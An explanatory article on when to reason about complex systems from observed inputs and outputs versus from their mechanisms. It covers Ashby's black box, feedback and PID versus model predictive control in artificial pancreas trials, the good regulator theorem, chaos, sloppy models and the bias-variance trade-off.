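# Black-box and white-box reasoning about complex systems: when to go by results and when by mechanism

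## What do "black box" and "white box" mean?

In engineering and the sciences, a black box is a system that an observer knows only through its inputs and outputs. A white box is a system whose inner parts the observer can see, or claims to know. The terms describe the observer's position more than the system itself, so the same car engine is a black box to most drivers and a white box to a mechanic. Black-box reasoning means predicting or steering a system from its observed inputs and outputs, with no claim about what is inside. White-box reasoning means predicting or steering it from a *mechanistic model*, which describes the parts and how they act on each other. The choice matters most with systems too complex to model in full, such as an economy or a human body. A doctor may choose a drug because she knows the chemistry it acts on, or because patients who took it lived longer than patients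 who did not, and these reasons sometimes favour different drugs.

A shower illustrates most of the other terms. The *input* is whatever a person can set, here the position of the tap, and the *output* is what they observe as a result, here the warmth of the water. If someone starts filling the kitchen sink and the shower runs cold, filling the sink is a *disturbance*, an outside influence that pushes the output off target. *Feedback* is adjusting an action in response to the gap between the result and the target, as when the bather turns the tap until the water is warm again. "Turn left if it's too cold and right if it's too hot" is an *outcome-based rule* because it sets the next action from measured results alone, so the bather can follow it without knowing how the boiler works. When the output that matters is slow or hard to observe, people use a *proxy measure* instead. For example,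 a school uses exam marks because it can't wait decades to see what its pupils remember.

### The sealed box

The black box began as a puzzle for electrical engineers. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) describes an engineer who is given a sealed box with terminals. He may apply any voltage to some of them and watch the others, and has to work out what he can about the contents. The problem sometimes arose in practice, as when a secret bomb-sight went wrong and somebody had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it for repair or scrap it. Ashby, a doctor who directed research at Barnwood House in Gloucester, wrote the book with sick patients in mind. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and Ashby wanted its students to ask what a machine does and leave aside what it is made of.

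Ashby's procedure starts with choosing which inputs to vary and which outputs to watch. He pictures the inputs as levers and the outputs as dials. The investigator moves the levers and records the positions of the levers and dials at each moment. Ashby calls this record the protocol. For a box that fell from a flying saucer, the protocol might include that the hum doubled in pitch when the investigator pushed a certain switch, and that the box grew 20°C hotter when he accidentally leaned on a button. An investigator who knows nothing about the box has no reason to prefer one way of moving the levers to another, so he can choose the first moves by throwing a die. Everything anyone can learn about the box, given those levers and dials, is some rearrangement of the protocol.

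Ashby gives a small example of this rearranging. The box has a switch with two positions, α and β, and a dial with four readings, f, g, h and j. The investigator notes both at seventeen successive moments, then sorts the notes by switch position to see which reading followed which. With the switch at α, h was followed by j all three times it came up, while at β it stayed at h. Each combination of switch position and reading that occurred always led to the same next reading, so he can write out a table of what follows what and declare the box predictable. One cell of the table stays empty. The reading g appeared only once, at the very start with the switch at α, and no movement of the switch brought it back, so he never finds out what would follow g at β. Ashby compares this to testing a new kind of enemy mine and having it explode, and to experimenting on an animal that learns, since the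 animal cannot return to its untaught state.

Often the same setting leads to different results at different times. The investigator can then look for an input they have missed, like a chemist whose reaction behaves erratically until they account for traces of chloride. Or they can stop trying to predict each step and check whether the averages are stable.

### Three gears or five

However long the protocol grows, it does not settle what is in the box. Ashby cites a result of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory: an indefinitely large number of relay circuits can produce any given behaviour. He also sets two machines side by side. In one, a shaft turns a heavy wheel through a spring while the wheel drags in a trough of liquid. The other is an electrical circuit with a coil, a resistor and a capacitor. A single equation covers both:

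a · d²z/dt² + b · dz/dt + c · z = w

Here w is the input and z is the output. For the wheel, a, b and c stand for its inertia, the friction of the liquid and the stiffness of the spring. The coil, the resistor and the capacitor set the corresponding values in the circuit. When these values match, both machines produce the same outputs for any sequence of inputs, so someone who could see only the inputs and outputs could not tell them apart, even with infinitely many tests.

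Wentworth (2019), in *Gears vs Behavior*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, built a definition on this fact. He imagines a gearbox with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. Hundreds of teams compete to predict the wheel's motion from the crank's, using hundreds of thousands of readings, and the winners combine their entries into a very accurate statistical model. Two such boxes, one with three gears in a row and one with five, can turn their wheels identically. Neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions, so the last gear in any odd-numbered row turns the same way as the first, and the gears in between don't affect the speed. The winning model fits both boxes equally well, so it can't be used to tell which has three gears and which has five.

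A mechanistic model, which Wentworth calls "gears-level", can correctly predict everything the box does and still be wrong about what is inside. For example, someone who believes a five-gear box has three gears will predict every turn of the wheel correctly, but opening the box will reveal the mistake. A statistical model can't be wrong in this way because it contains no claim about gears.

The boxes are identical only in the inputs and outputs that the teams chose to record. Five gears have more friction than three, and someone turning the crank or listening at the casing might well notice the difference. Ashby makes the same point about a radio set, which has one diagram of connections for an electrician and another for somebody interested in which parts hold up which others. On this view, taking off the lid is a drastic way to observe more outputs.

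A system's behaviour does give some evidence about its internals. Wentworth points out that if the wheel's motion depends only on what the crank is doing now, the box probably holds no flywheel. Prior knowledge helps much more. In the nineteenth century the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times and found small, definite biases. In 1979 the physicist E. T. Jaynes combined Wolf's data with knowledge of how a craftsman cuts a cube and hollows out the pips, and concluded that one die was slightly short along the axis from the 3 to the 4. He could not have reached that conclusion from the rolls alone. Anyone who found the die could check it with calipers.

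Looking inside a system helps most when the system is *out of distribution*, meaning outside the range of conditions in which it developed or in which someone learned the rule for handling it. A driver who learned on dry roads is out of distribution on ice. In Wentworth's example, a motor turns the crank. If all the readings come from people turning it by hand, the statistical model has no data at motor speed, but someone who has seen the gears can work out what they will do.

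### Is there anything in between?

Wentworth holds that the distinction is binary. In the discussion after his essay, he argued that a model either makes some claim about internal structure or makes none, and that the first division of the box changes what a person can do with it. For example, someone who has correctly split a gearbox into two smaller gearboxes with no hidden link between them can predict how one will run after a hammer has wrecked the other, even if their data include no hammer blows.

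*Gears in understanding* (Valentine, 2017), the post that gave the forum its gear metaphor, describes a spectrum from unconnected facts to a system of axioms. For example, Valentine's mother likes learning about history. A stranger can only memorise this fact, whereas Valentine could forget it and guess it again from a general sense of what she is like. But Valentine could not say what she is feeling at this minute, so Valentine's model of her seems to have some gears and to be missing a great many.

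Several of Wentworth's readers also preferred a sliding scale, and added that every mechanistic model stops at parts it leaves unopened. The drawing of the gearbox, for example, doesn't explain what keeps a steel tooth rigid. Ashby had already concluded in 1956 that all real objects are black boxes. He wrote that a bicycle seems to hide nothing, yet the rider can't see the forces between atoms that hold the pedal together. Wentworth replied that the bottom-level parts are indeed always black boxes, but that the top-level division determines how to classify the model. A theory of bargaining has structure because it contains two bargainers, even if it treats each of them as a black box. An average of several forecasts has no such structure, even if each forecast came from a detailed mechanism.

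Wentworth's is the more useful definition because it comes with a test, which is whether opening the box could show the model to be false. But his critics are right that, in practice, it also matters how much of the system a model covers. A mechanistic model that covers a tenth of the parts passes the test just as one that covers them all does, but nobody repairing the machine would consider them equally useful.

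### Simple and complicated

Whether a model is a black box or a white box depends on whether it includes claims about the system's inner workings, not on how complex the model is. People often confuse the two, taking "black box" to mean "crude" and "white box" to mean "sophisticated", or, in software, taking "black box" to mean "too complicated to follow". Weather forecasting has simple and complex models of both kinds.

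| | Simple | Complicated |
|---|---|---|
| **Black box** | A rule of thumb: tomorrow will be like today | A large statistical model: thousands of numbers fitted to decades of weather records |
| **White box** | A textbook theory: moist air cools as it rises over a hill, and drops its water | A detailed simulation: a computer works out the motion, heat and moisture of the air, cell by cell, across a continent |

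A short rule such as "The wheel turns twice for each turn of the crank" is as black-box as a hundred thousand readings. The table also shows why a comparison between a rule of thumb and a simulation is hard to interpret. They differ both in length and in whether they describe the mechanism, so if the rule of thumb does better, the reason may be that it ignores the mechanism or that it is short. A comparison within one row or one column is easier to interpret because only one of these differs.

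A simple model isn't necessarily a poor one. Ashby's example is the arithmetic of odd and even numbers, in which odd times odd gives odd and every other product is even. These rules are a tiny part of the truth about multiplication, but they are complete in themselves. Knowing only that 2 × 2 is 4, 2 × 4 is 8 and 4 × 4 is 16 is incomplete in a worse way, because it doesn't cover the next step, 4 × 8. Whether a simplification works depends on which differences it ignores. If an observer treats two states that lead to different results as the same, a perfectly regular machine will seem unpredictable.

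### Four different jobs

The better approach may also depend on the task. *Predicting* means forming an expectation of the output, and a good record is often enough for that. *Steering* means choosing inputs to get the output one wants, which calls for a record of what happens when the inputs are changed. A falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing the needle back up doesn't prevent it. Ashby's investigator moves the levers himself, so his protocol contains evidence about what moving them does, which a record made only by watching may lack. With the right kind of experience, one can steer a system without seeing inside it. A child learns to work a door handle without seeing the latch, and to ride a bicycle knowing only that pressure on the pedals makes the wheels go round.

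*Repairing* is harder from outside. When the chain comes off, the child's rule stops working, and the child can't use it to find the fault. Black-box evidence can still settle whether a repair is worth attempting, which was the whole question with the bomb-sight. *Explaining* means saying why an output came about, and good results can wrongly suggest that someone is able to do this. Valentine describes a pupil who adds 25 and 18, carries the 1 and gets the right answer without knowing what the 1 stands for. The pupil predicts and calculates as well as anyone, but couldn't work out the teacher's instruction again after forgetting it.

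*Functional reasoning* means predicting what a system will do from what it was designed or evolved to do. It requires neither a record of the system's inputs and outputs nor a look inside. A hotel guest who sets an unfamiliar alarm clock for seven expects it to sound at seven, without having tested or opened it. The expectation fails if the clock is broken or the guest has misjudged what it is for. *Your body is not a white box* applies this reasoning to human health, treating the body as built for the life of hunter-gatherers. It calls this black-box thinking, although the prediction comes from a claim about the body's past and not from a record of its inputs and outputs.

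## Can a system be kept on target without a model of its inside?

Often it can, and a little arithmetic shows how. Take a machine with one input and one output, where

output = 10 + a × input

and a is a fixed number that the operator doesn't know. The operator wants an output of 20. The input starts at 0, so the output starts at 10, and the error (the target minus the output) is also 10. The operator follows a single rule: at every step, add 0.3 times the error to the input.

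Suppose a is 2. The first step raises the input to 3 and the output to 16, which leaves an error of 4. The next step adds 1.2 to the input and leaves an error of 1.6. The corrections shrink with the error as the input approaches 5, the value that gives an output of 20. The operator brings the output to the target without working out what a is.

Each correction changes the output by 0.3 × a × error, so each error is (1 − 0.3a) times the one before it. The errors shrink toward zero if that multiplier is between −1 and 1, which requires a to be between 0 and about 6.67.

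| a | Multiplier | Errors at successive steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 10, 4, 1.6, 0.64 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 10, −2, 0.4, −0.08 |
| 8 | −1.4 | 10, −14, 19.6, −27.4 |
| −1 | 1.3 | 10, 13, 16.9, 22.0 |

With a = 4, the output overshoots to 22 and then settles faster than it did with a = 2. With a = 8, each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to correct. With a negative a, raising the input lowers the output, so every correction increases the error.

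Delay can make the same rule unstable. If the operator's readings are always one step old and a = 4, the errors run 10, −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2, 19.1, 12.9, −10.1, −25.5, in ever wider swings. When the output first passes the target, the operator still sees the old error of 10 and keeps raising the input. People scald themselves in the same way when they keep turning up a shower that is slow to respond. A one-step delay halves the largest a for which the rule works, from 6.67 to 3.33, and a two-step delay lowers it to about 2.06. Smaller corrections can restore stability. If the operator adds 0.1 times the error instead of 0.3, the errors die out at a = 4 even with the one-step delay.

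### The planner's bet

Suppose a planner believes that a is 2. She needs 10 more units of output, so she sets the input to 5. If she is right, she hits the target at once, while the operator is still 0.64 short after three steps. If a is really 4, the output jumps to 30 and stays there, 10 too high, until somebody checks it.

Checking the output may not be enough. If the planner sees the 30 but still trusts her value of a, she takes 5 off the input, which sends the output back to 10. Then she adds 5 again, and the output keeps bouncing between 10 and 30. The operator also behaves like a planner with a rough guess, but one who checks after every move, since someone who believed that a was 3.33 would correct by 0.3 times the error. This works as long as the true a is positive and less than twice the guess. Progress is slow if a is far below the guess, but the output still approaches the target,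 so an operator who is unsure of a should guess high.

The operator needs to know which way the input moves the output, roughly how strong that effect could be at most, and how long the result takes to show. The operator can learn all of this by changing the input and watching the output, without looking inside the machine. The operator also needs an output that can be measured soon enough to act on, and a machine that will survive the errors along the way. These conditions are harder to meet in practice. Fishery managers who cut the permitted catch after a poor survey are using feedback, but if they overshoot, they may lose years of fish.

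### PID control and model predictive control

Engineers call the operator's rule *integral control*, because the input at any moment is a multiple of the sum of all past errors. It is one of three terms in *proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control*:

input = P × (error now) + I × (sum of errors so far) + D × (latest change in the error)

The proportional term reacts to the present error, and on its own it usually leaves the output short of the target. If the operator set the input to 0.3 times the current error, instead of adding that amount to it, the output with a = 2 would settle at 13.75, which is 6.25 below the target. It can't get closer because the input shrinks as the error does. The integral term solves this, since a running total keeps its value when the error reaches zero. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, so it reduces the input when the output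 is already approaching the target quickly. It also reacts to sensor noise, so engineers often keep it small or leave it out.

P, I and D are three numbers that an engineer can find by trial and error or calculate from a model of the machine. Either way, the controller itself contains no description of the machine.

*Model predictive control (MPC)* uses a model at every step. A computer takes the latest reading and forecasts the output over some period ahead for various sequences of inputs. It picks the sequence with the best forecast, applies only the first input, and starts again with the next reading. For example, according to *Closed-loop therapy*, the Omnipod 5 insulin pump forecasts the wearer's glucose for the next 60 minutes and repeats the forecast every 5 minutes. Because the method compares whole sequences, it can stay within limits, such as how far a valve opens, and can act before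 a predicted error occurs.

The contrast between PID as black-box reasoning and MPC as white-box reasoning is only partly accurate. MPC needs a model that forecasts outputs from inputs, but this can be a statistical fit to past records that doesn't describe the system's parts. MPC is also a form of feedback, because it constantly re-measures the system and can correct errors that would persist if the input were set only once.

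Chemical plants and refineries often use both PID and MPC. PID controllers hold individual flows, pressures and temperatures at their targets, correcting them every second or so. An MPC program, running perhaps once a minute, chooses those targets. It handles problems that a single PID loop can't, such as adjusting a heater that disturbs three other temperatures, or finding the most profitable way to run close to a safety limit. This division also makes the modelling easier. The PID loops compensate for sticky valves and small disturbances, so the MPC model can ignore these and assume that each loop roughly meets its target. If the MPC program fails, the loops can carry on at their last targets.

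### A trial of the two in people with diabetes

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body take glucose out of the blood. An *artificial pancreas* is a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a program that sets the dose every few minutes. Controlling glucose this way resembles controlling the delayed version of the operator's machine. The sensor and the insulin are both under the skin, so readings lag behind blood glucose and doses take time to work. Nobody can take a dose back once the pump has delivered it.

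*Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a review, praises proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control for its simplicity and robustness but notes that it can respond only after glucose has changed, a handicap after meals. According to *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes*, researchers came to favour model predictive control (MPC) because its forecasts offset the delays and they could fit the model to each patient. Others disagreed, including Steil (2013), who argued for PID in *Algorithms for a Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas*, based on a meta-analysis of the clinical studies to that point.

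In 2016 Pinsker and colleagues published a randomised comparison of the two controllers. After a pilot with 10 people, 20 adults with type 1 diabetes each spent two supervised sessions of 27.5 hours on an artificial pancreas, using a different controller each time, in random order. The sessions were five days to two weeks apart, according to the trial's registry entry, Sansum Diabetes Research Institute's *MPC Versus PID for Closed Loop Insulin Delivery*. Participants ate a dinner with 65 grams of carbohydrate and a breakfast with 50 grams, and took insulin for both at mealtime. Then they ate a 65-gram lunch without telling the system, as someone might if they forgot.

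Glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 74.4% of the time under MPC and 63.7% under PID (p = 0.020), a difference of about three hours per session. Average glucose was 138 mg/dL under MPC and 160 under PID, and the gap was wider in the five hours after the unannounced lunch, when the averages were 181 and 220. Time below 70 mg/dL, where low glucose becomes dangerous, did not differ significantly. Steil criticised the study in a letter, and the investigators' 2017 reply, *Response to Comment on Pinsker et al*, reports that the two controllers gave the same overall dose of insulin; MPC did better by giving it at different times.

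This is fair evidence that forecasting helps when delays are long and meals come without warning. But it comes from 20 people at one site for about a day each, and everyone involved knew which controller was running. Two of the investigators held patents on the MPC algorithm and received royalties from them. One of them, Eyal Dassau, said in the Harvard engineering school's statement *In the fight to control glucose levels* that the result wouldn't end the debate because both controllers worked well.

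Both controllers relied on a model, which makes the trial harder to use as a comparison of black-box and white-box reasoning. The investigators designed both from the same personalised model of how glucose responds to insulin. They also gave the PID controller a correction for insulin that had not yet taken effect, and ran both systems alongside a program that predicted dangerously low glucose. The trial therefore compared a controller that runs a model during treatment with one whose P, I and D settings engineers had chosen beforehand using a model, and it included no controller tuned by results alone. In the investigators' earlier computer simulations, PID had done slightly but not significantly better, so even a detailed simulation of the body had not shown which controller would do better in people.

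Later comparisons haven't settled which method is better. Wyciślok and Śmieja (2023), in *Robustness of closed-loop glucose control systems*, ran both on 1,000 simulated patients and found both reasonably safe. *Effectiveness and safety of a model predictive control (MPC) algorithm*, a meta-analysis, pooled trials comparing each method with conventional insulin treatment. Time in range rose by 12.6 percentage points with MPC and 9.6 with PID, but the interval around the PID figure ran from −3.7 to 22.9, which is far too wide to rank the two methods.

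Comparisons of commercial systems don't make clear whether PID or MPC works better. Medtronic's pumps use PID, according to *The Artificial Pancreas and Type 1 Diabetes*, and Omnipod 5 uses MPC. In *Real‐world glycaemic outcomes observed with the use of Medtronic 780G, Tandem Control‐IQ*, Khan, Sivanantham and colleagues (2026) followed 213 adults at a London hospital trust who had moved to one of three systems. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they found that time in range rose by 21.1 percentage points with the Medtronic 780G, 15.2 with Omnipod 5 and 10.1 with Control-IQ. But patients had chosen or been offered their systems rather than being randomly assigned to them, and the systems used different glucose sensors, so Khan and colleagues decline to call any of them superior. They also report that no randomised trial had directly compared commercial systems. In *Glycaemic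 control and variability with different commercially available hybrid closed loop systems*, which pooled 37 trials, the 780G had the highest time in range of any system in adults, at 74.4%, and the lowest in studies of under-18s, at 59.3%. The same system would be unlikely to rank both first and last if the choice between PID and MPC decided the outcome. Sensors, target settings and the people wearing the pumps probably matter at least as much.

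### Must a good regulator be a model?

People have long complained that PID reacts too late. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, called feedback from errors a primitive method because it can correct an error only after the error has occurred. In their example, when a cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But when an experimenter blows ice-cold air over the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. Engineers call this *feedforward*, which means acting on the cause of a disturbance before its effect arrives. The cow uses feedback as a backup.

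"Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System", which Ashby, who also wrote about sealed boxes, published with the engineer Roger Conant, challenges much of the case for black-box steering. If the title is right, an operator who knows nothing about the machine either regulates it badly or has a model of it without realising. Conant and Ashby thought their theorem moved model-making "from optional to compulsory" for designers, and that a successful brain must model its environment.

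They divide the world into sets. S contains the possible states of the system, such as the positions of aircraft around an airport and the fuel in their tanks. R contains the regulator's actions, such as instructions from the control tower. A state and an action together determine an outcome in the set Z. Disturbances, such as snow, act on S and tend to push outcomes away from the good ones. Each state has a fixed probability, and a regulator is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each state.

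To define success, Conant and Ashby use *entropy*, a measure of how spread out the outcomes are:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs, and it grows as outcomes become more varied. They define the best regulator as one that makes H(Z) as small as possible. They chose this measure because it works even for outcomes that can only be classified, such as the species of fish in a trawl. Its drawback is that it doesn't depend on which outcome occurs. The paper introduces regulation with the example of a hunter shooting at a pheasant, and by this measure a hunter who always misses does as well as one who always hits.

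### The proof, and how little it needs

An example shows the central idea of the proof. Suppose half of all days are cold and half are mild. On mild days the heating stays off and the room is comfortable. On cold days a controller tosses a coin and heats the room to a comfortable temperature only if it lands heads; otherwise the room stays chilly. The room is then comfortable on three days in four, and the entropy of the outcomes is 0.81 bits. If the controller always heats on cold days, the room is comfortable every day and the entropy falls to zero.

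The same method works for any regulator that responds to one state with actions that lead to different outcomes. A designer can shift probability towards whichever of those outcomes is already more common overall, or towards either if they are equally common, which makes the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lowers its entropy. A regulator that already achieves the lowest possible entropy can't be improved this way, so it must produce only one outcome for each state.

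An optimal controller may still act partly at random. If a radiator and a fan heater would warm the room equally well, the controller can choose between them at random without raising the entropy. Conant and Ashby call this unnecessary complexity and remove it by choosing one of the two and sticking to it. The theorem proves only that the simplest optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, meaning a rule that gives exactly one action for each state.

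A function of the state is much weaker than a model in the ordinary sense. "Heat when it's cold and switch off when it's mild" is such a function, and somebody could find it by trial and error. The function can even be constant. A closed shutter keeps a room dark at noon and at midnight, so it regulates darkness perfectly while doing the same thing in every state, and it would be strange to call it a model of the sun. Conant and Ashby saw part of the difficulty. They admit that one could seem to make almost any such claim true by adjusting the definitions, and they accept that some optimal regulators are not models, though they regard these as more complex than necessary. They still drew the strong conclusion, which their proof doesn't support.

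Wentworth, who gave the gearbox example, described another gap in 2021. In the proof, the regulator's actions can depend directly on the true state, as if the tower knew the exact position and fuel of every aircraft. The regulator therefore doesn't need to reconstruct anything.

### When a memory has to be a model

Wentworth repaired the theorem in two stages. He first gave the regulator imperfect data about the state and required it to choose the action with the best expected result instead of minimizing entropy. If two sets of data imply the same probabilities for the state, the same action is best for both, so the simplest optimal regulator's action depends only on those probabilities. But a table that matches data to actions would still meet this condition, even if nobody calculated the probabilities.

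To get a model inside the regulator, he supplied its information in two stages. The regulator first receives some data and has to select what to store, and only later receives its task. A guide who walks through a valley in the morning and leads a party across it after dark has a similar problem. If he knows in the morning that they will want the inn, he can remember only "left at the oak, right at the mill". If they might ask for any house in the valley, he needs something like a map.

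Wentworth requires the regulator to perform optimally with the smallest possible memory, and the later tasks to vary enough that any two different beliefs about the state would call for different actions in at least one of them. The memory must then hold exactly the probability of each system state given the early data. With less information, the regulator would treat two different beliefs as the same and perform less than optimally on some task. Any further information would only distinguish between data that give the states the same probabilities, so the memory could be made smaller.

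This theorem shows when a regulator needs a model, and it favours black-box steering more than Conant and Ashby's title does. The operator with the target of 20 has only one task, as does a thermostat. A fuller picture of the system is worth keeping when unforeseen tasks may arise. Even then, the theorem requires only that the memory contain the right information about the system's state. The memory's parts need not match the system's parts, so the theorem doesn't show that the regulator needs a mechanistic model.

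### The doorstop

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, took a different approach and proved a theorem that covers every good regulator. In their model, at each step an agent acts, its environment changes and sends back a signal, and the agent's internal state changes in response. An observer decides which combined states of agent and environment count as good, for example those in which a room is between 19 °C and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if there is some set of good combined states that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

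Each internal state of the agent occurs alongside certain environment states in that collection. Virgo and colleagues treat the list of those environment states as what the agent "believes" about its environment when it is in that internal state. They prove that the lists change as a careful reasoner's beliefs would. If a person knew that the environment was in one of the states on the old list, and then saw the agent's action and the returning signal, every state they would still consider possible would be on the new list. The new list may also include extra states, as if the reasoner had forgotten something. The proof takes only a few lines, because saying that the lists update consistently is another way of saying that the pair never leaves the collection.

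So an observer can attribute a model to any good regulator. How informative the attribution is depends on the case. Virgo and colleagues give a doorstop as an example of an empty attribution. It has only one internal state, so it has only one belief, which never changes. A detective is at the other extreme, with beliefs that change with each clue and success that depends on those changes. The operator's machine lies between the two. Once the output has settled at 20, the input rests at 5 if a is 2 and at 2.5 if a is 4. An observer could say that an input of 5 expresses the belief that a is 2, and would be right every time, even though the rule contains no estimate of a and the operator may never have thought about a.

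Used this way, the word "model" loses most of its meaning. A model in this sense depends partly on the observer, and another observer might attribute a different one to the same device. Virgo and colleagues accept this, but they reject the practical lesson that Conant and Ashby drew. If even a doorstop has a model, the theorem gives a designer no reason to start by building one.

### What a controller does have to contain

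Control theory has a stricter result, the *internal model principle*, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in 1976. It concerns disturbances that don't go away, such as a constant push, a steady drift or a regular swing. If a controller must bring the error all the way to zero despite such a disturbance, and must still do so if the system's parameters change slightly, it must use feedback from the error and contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

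A planner who knew a and the starting output exactly could hit the target without feedback. But she would fail the requirement about slight changes, because she would miss as soon as either number changed.

The operator's rule already satisfies the principle. The disturbance there is constant, and a running total can generate a constant because it keeps its value when nothing is added to it. This is why the integral term reached the target and the proportional term stopped 6.25 short. But suppose the machine also warms up, so that its output drifts upwards by 1 at each step. With a = 2, the operator's rule now leaves the output about 1.67 too high indefinitely, because the corrections offset each step's drift but don't remove the existing error. Removing it takes a second running total, which adds up the values of the first and so can produce a steady slope.

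The copy models how the disturbance behaves over time, not how the machine works, so the same running total works for a boiler or a ship's rudder. To cancel a daily swing in temperature, an engineer has to build in an oscillation that repeats every twenty-four hours. She can read that period off a chart of past temperatures without knowing whether the swing comes from the sun or the neighbours' heating.

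## Why can a simple rule predict better than a detailed model?

A detailed model describes more of the system than a rule of thumb does, but it can predict worse because every added detail is one more thing to get wrong. In a complex system, small errors in the details can become large errors in the forecast. A forecaster has to commit before the result is in, and so can't correct mistakes along the way as an operator who keeps checking the output can.

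### Long chains

Suppose someone believes that a food supplement prevents heart attacks because it survives digestion, enters the blood, reaches the artery walls, reduces inflammation there, and so on through ten steps. If each step is 90% likely to be right and the steps are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9^10, or about 35%. This is one reason drugs with convincing mechanisms can fail in trials. A researcher can test the supplement without knowing whether any of the steps is right, by giving it to a random half of a large group and comparing the number of heart attacks in the two halves.

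A chain of reasoning with mistakes in it sometimes reaches the right conclusion. Suppose that at each step we predict only whether more of one thing means more or less of the next. Two mistakes about direction cancel out, so the final prediction is right whenever the number of mistakes is even. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of being right, the final prediction is right 55% of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

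The 35% figure depends on the ten steps being independent. If they all rest on one assumption that is 90% likely to be true, they are all right 90% of the time. Measuring an intermediate result also reduces the number of steps that have to be taken on trust. If people taking the supplement are found to have less inflammation in their arteries, we no longer have to rely on the steps about digestion and blood. So the calculation gives the most reason to doubt a chain assembled from textbook facts whose intermediate steps nobody has checked.

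### Chaos

In some systems, errors grow even when every step of the model is right. A standard example is the *logistic map*, a model of a population that breeds once a year and runs short of food when it is crowded:

next year = r × (this year) × (1 − this year)

The equation gives the population as a fraction of its largest possible size, and r sets how fast the population grows. Suppose r is 4, and two populations start at 0.30 and 0.31. After seven years the first is at 0.87 and the second is at 0.03, although the equation contains no randomness. Mathematicians call this sensitivity to small differences *chaos*.

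With r at 4, small errors double each year on average. Ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand, so a census a thousand times more precise extends a useful forecast by only about ten years. NOAA's *Study showing how small errors in observations and models can impact predictability*, a summary from the US weather and ocean agency, shows that if the forecaster's version of the logistic map is also slightly wrong, then beyond a certain point, better measurements of the starting population stop extending the forecast.

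Averages can be predictable further ahead than individual values. A forecaster can't predict the temperature in Paris on a particular day next July, but can predict that July will be warmer on average than January.

### Different numbers, same fit

A *parameter* is a number in a model, such as a growth rate, that the modeller has to measure or estimate. Many values may fit the past data. For example, a yearly count of a population shows only the difference between births and deaths. If the population grows by 2% a year, births might be 5% and deaths 3%, or births might be 12% and deaths 10%. Both versions give the same forecast until one rate changes without the other. If a disease doubles the death rate, the first population shrinks by 1% a year and the second by 8%.

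Models of the chemistry inside cells often have dozens of parameters. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007) examined how much a model's behaviour changes when its parameters change together in various combinations. A few combinations had large effects and many had almost none, with sensitivities spread fairly evenly over many powers of ten. They call such models *sloppy*. They had already found this pattern in one model, and they found it again in all sixteen others they took from the literature. The fit to the data worsens with the square of a parameter change, so if the fit is a million times less sensitive to one combination than to another, the data determine that combination about a thousand times less precisely.

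Researchers could measure each parameter directly in the laboratory, but Gutenkunst and colleagues argue that concentrating on parameter values may be a very inefficient way to get a useful model. In the population example, suppose researchers measure births as 5% and deaths as 3%, each with an independent error of about 1 percentage point. Their estimate of growth is then 2%, with an error of about 1.4 points. Counting the population twice could easily give a better estimate. A forecast may depend on a combination of parameters that the data determine well, even if the data hardly determine each one separately. Sloppiness is therefore less of a problem for a model fitted to the system's overall behaviour than for one built from separately measured parts.

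Different structures can fit the same data too, as with the three-gear and five-gear boxes. In *Higher-order interactions in ecology can be hidden in plain sight*, Calleja-Solanas, Lamata-Otín and colleagues (2026) studied simulated communities in which the effect of one species on another could depend on a third. In some cases, models in which species interacted only in pairs accurately reproduced the same population records.

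### Correcting one part

If a model contains several errors, correcting one of them can make its forecasts worse. Suppose a household budget leaves out a £200 repair bill and a £200 tax refund. It still forecasts the right balance at the end of the month, because the two omissions cancel out. Adding only the bill makes the budget more complete but the forecast £200 too low.

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a related result about policy, the *theory of the second best*. The best outcome in an economy requires several conditions to hold at once, and if one can't be met, meeting the others may make things worse.

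Suppose a town has one steel producer. Steel costs 20 per ton to make, and each ton causes 40 in pollution damage that the producer doesn't pay for and the town can't tax. The price per ton is 100 minus the number of tons on sale. The producer makes the most profit by selling 40 tons at a price of 60. If the town breaks up the monopoly, competition pushes the price down to 20 and sales rise to 80 tons. The value of the steel to buyers, minus the costs of production and pollution, falls from 800 to zero, because the monopoly's lower output had also limited pollution.

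The theorem shows that bringing one part closer to the ideal doesn't always improve the whole, but not that partial corrections usually do harm. If the damage were only 5 per ton, breaking up the monopoly would raise the net benefit from 2,200 to 2,800. To find out whether a particular correction helps, somebody has to know how the parts interact, or make the change and measure the overall result.

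### Bias, variance and noise

Statisticians have a formula for the trade-off between simple and detailed predictions:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

*Bias* is how far the average prediction would be from the truth if the forecaster repeated the exercise with many different samples of data. *Variance* is how much the predictions would change from one sample to another. *Noise* is variation in the outcome that no method could predict from the available information. A rule that ignores the data has no variance but may have a large bias. A flexible model with many parameters may have little bias, but its predictions depend heavily on the sample.

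Suppose each person has a typical weight loss on a diet, and these vary around the population average with a standard deviation of 1 kg. Someone can try the diet to estimate their own typical loss, but changes in water weight, illness and holidays add noise with a standard deviation of 3 kg to each trial. They could instead use the population average, which is wrong by however much they differ from it. The average of their own trials has no bias, but its variance is 9 kg² divided by the number of trials. They could also combine the two estimates.

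| Own trials | Squared error: population average | Squared error: own average | Squared error: best mix | Weight on own average in the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 27 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 75% |

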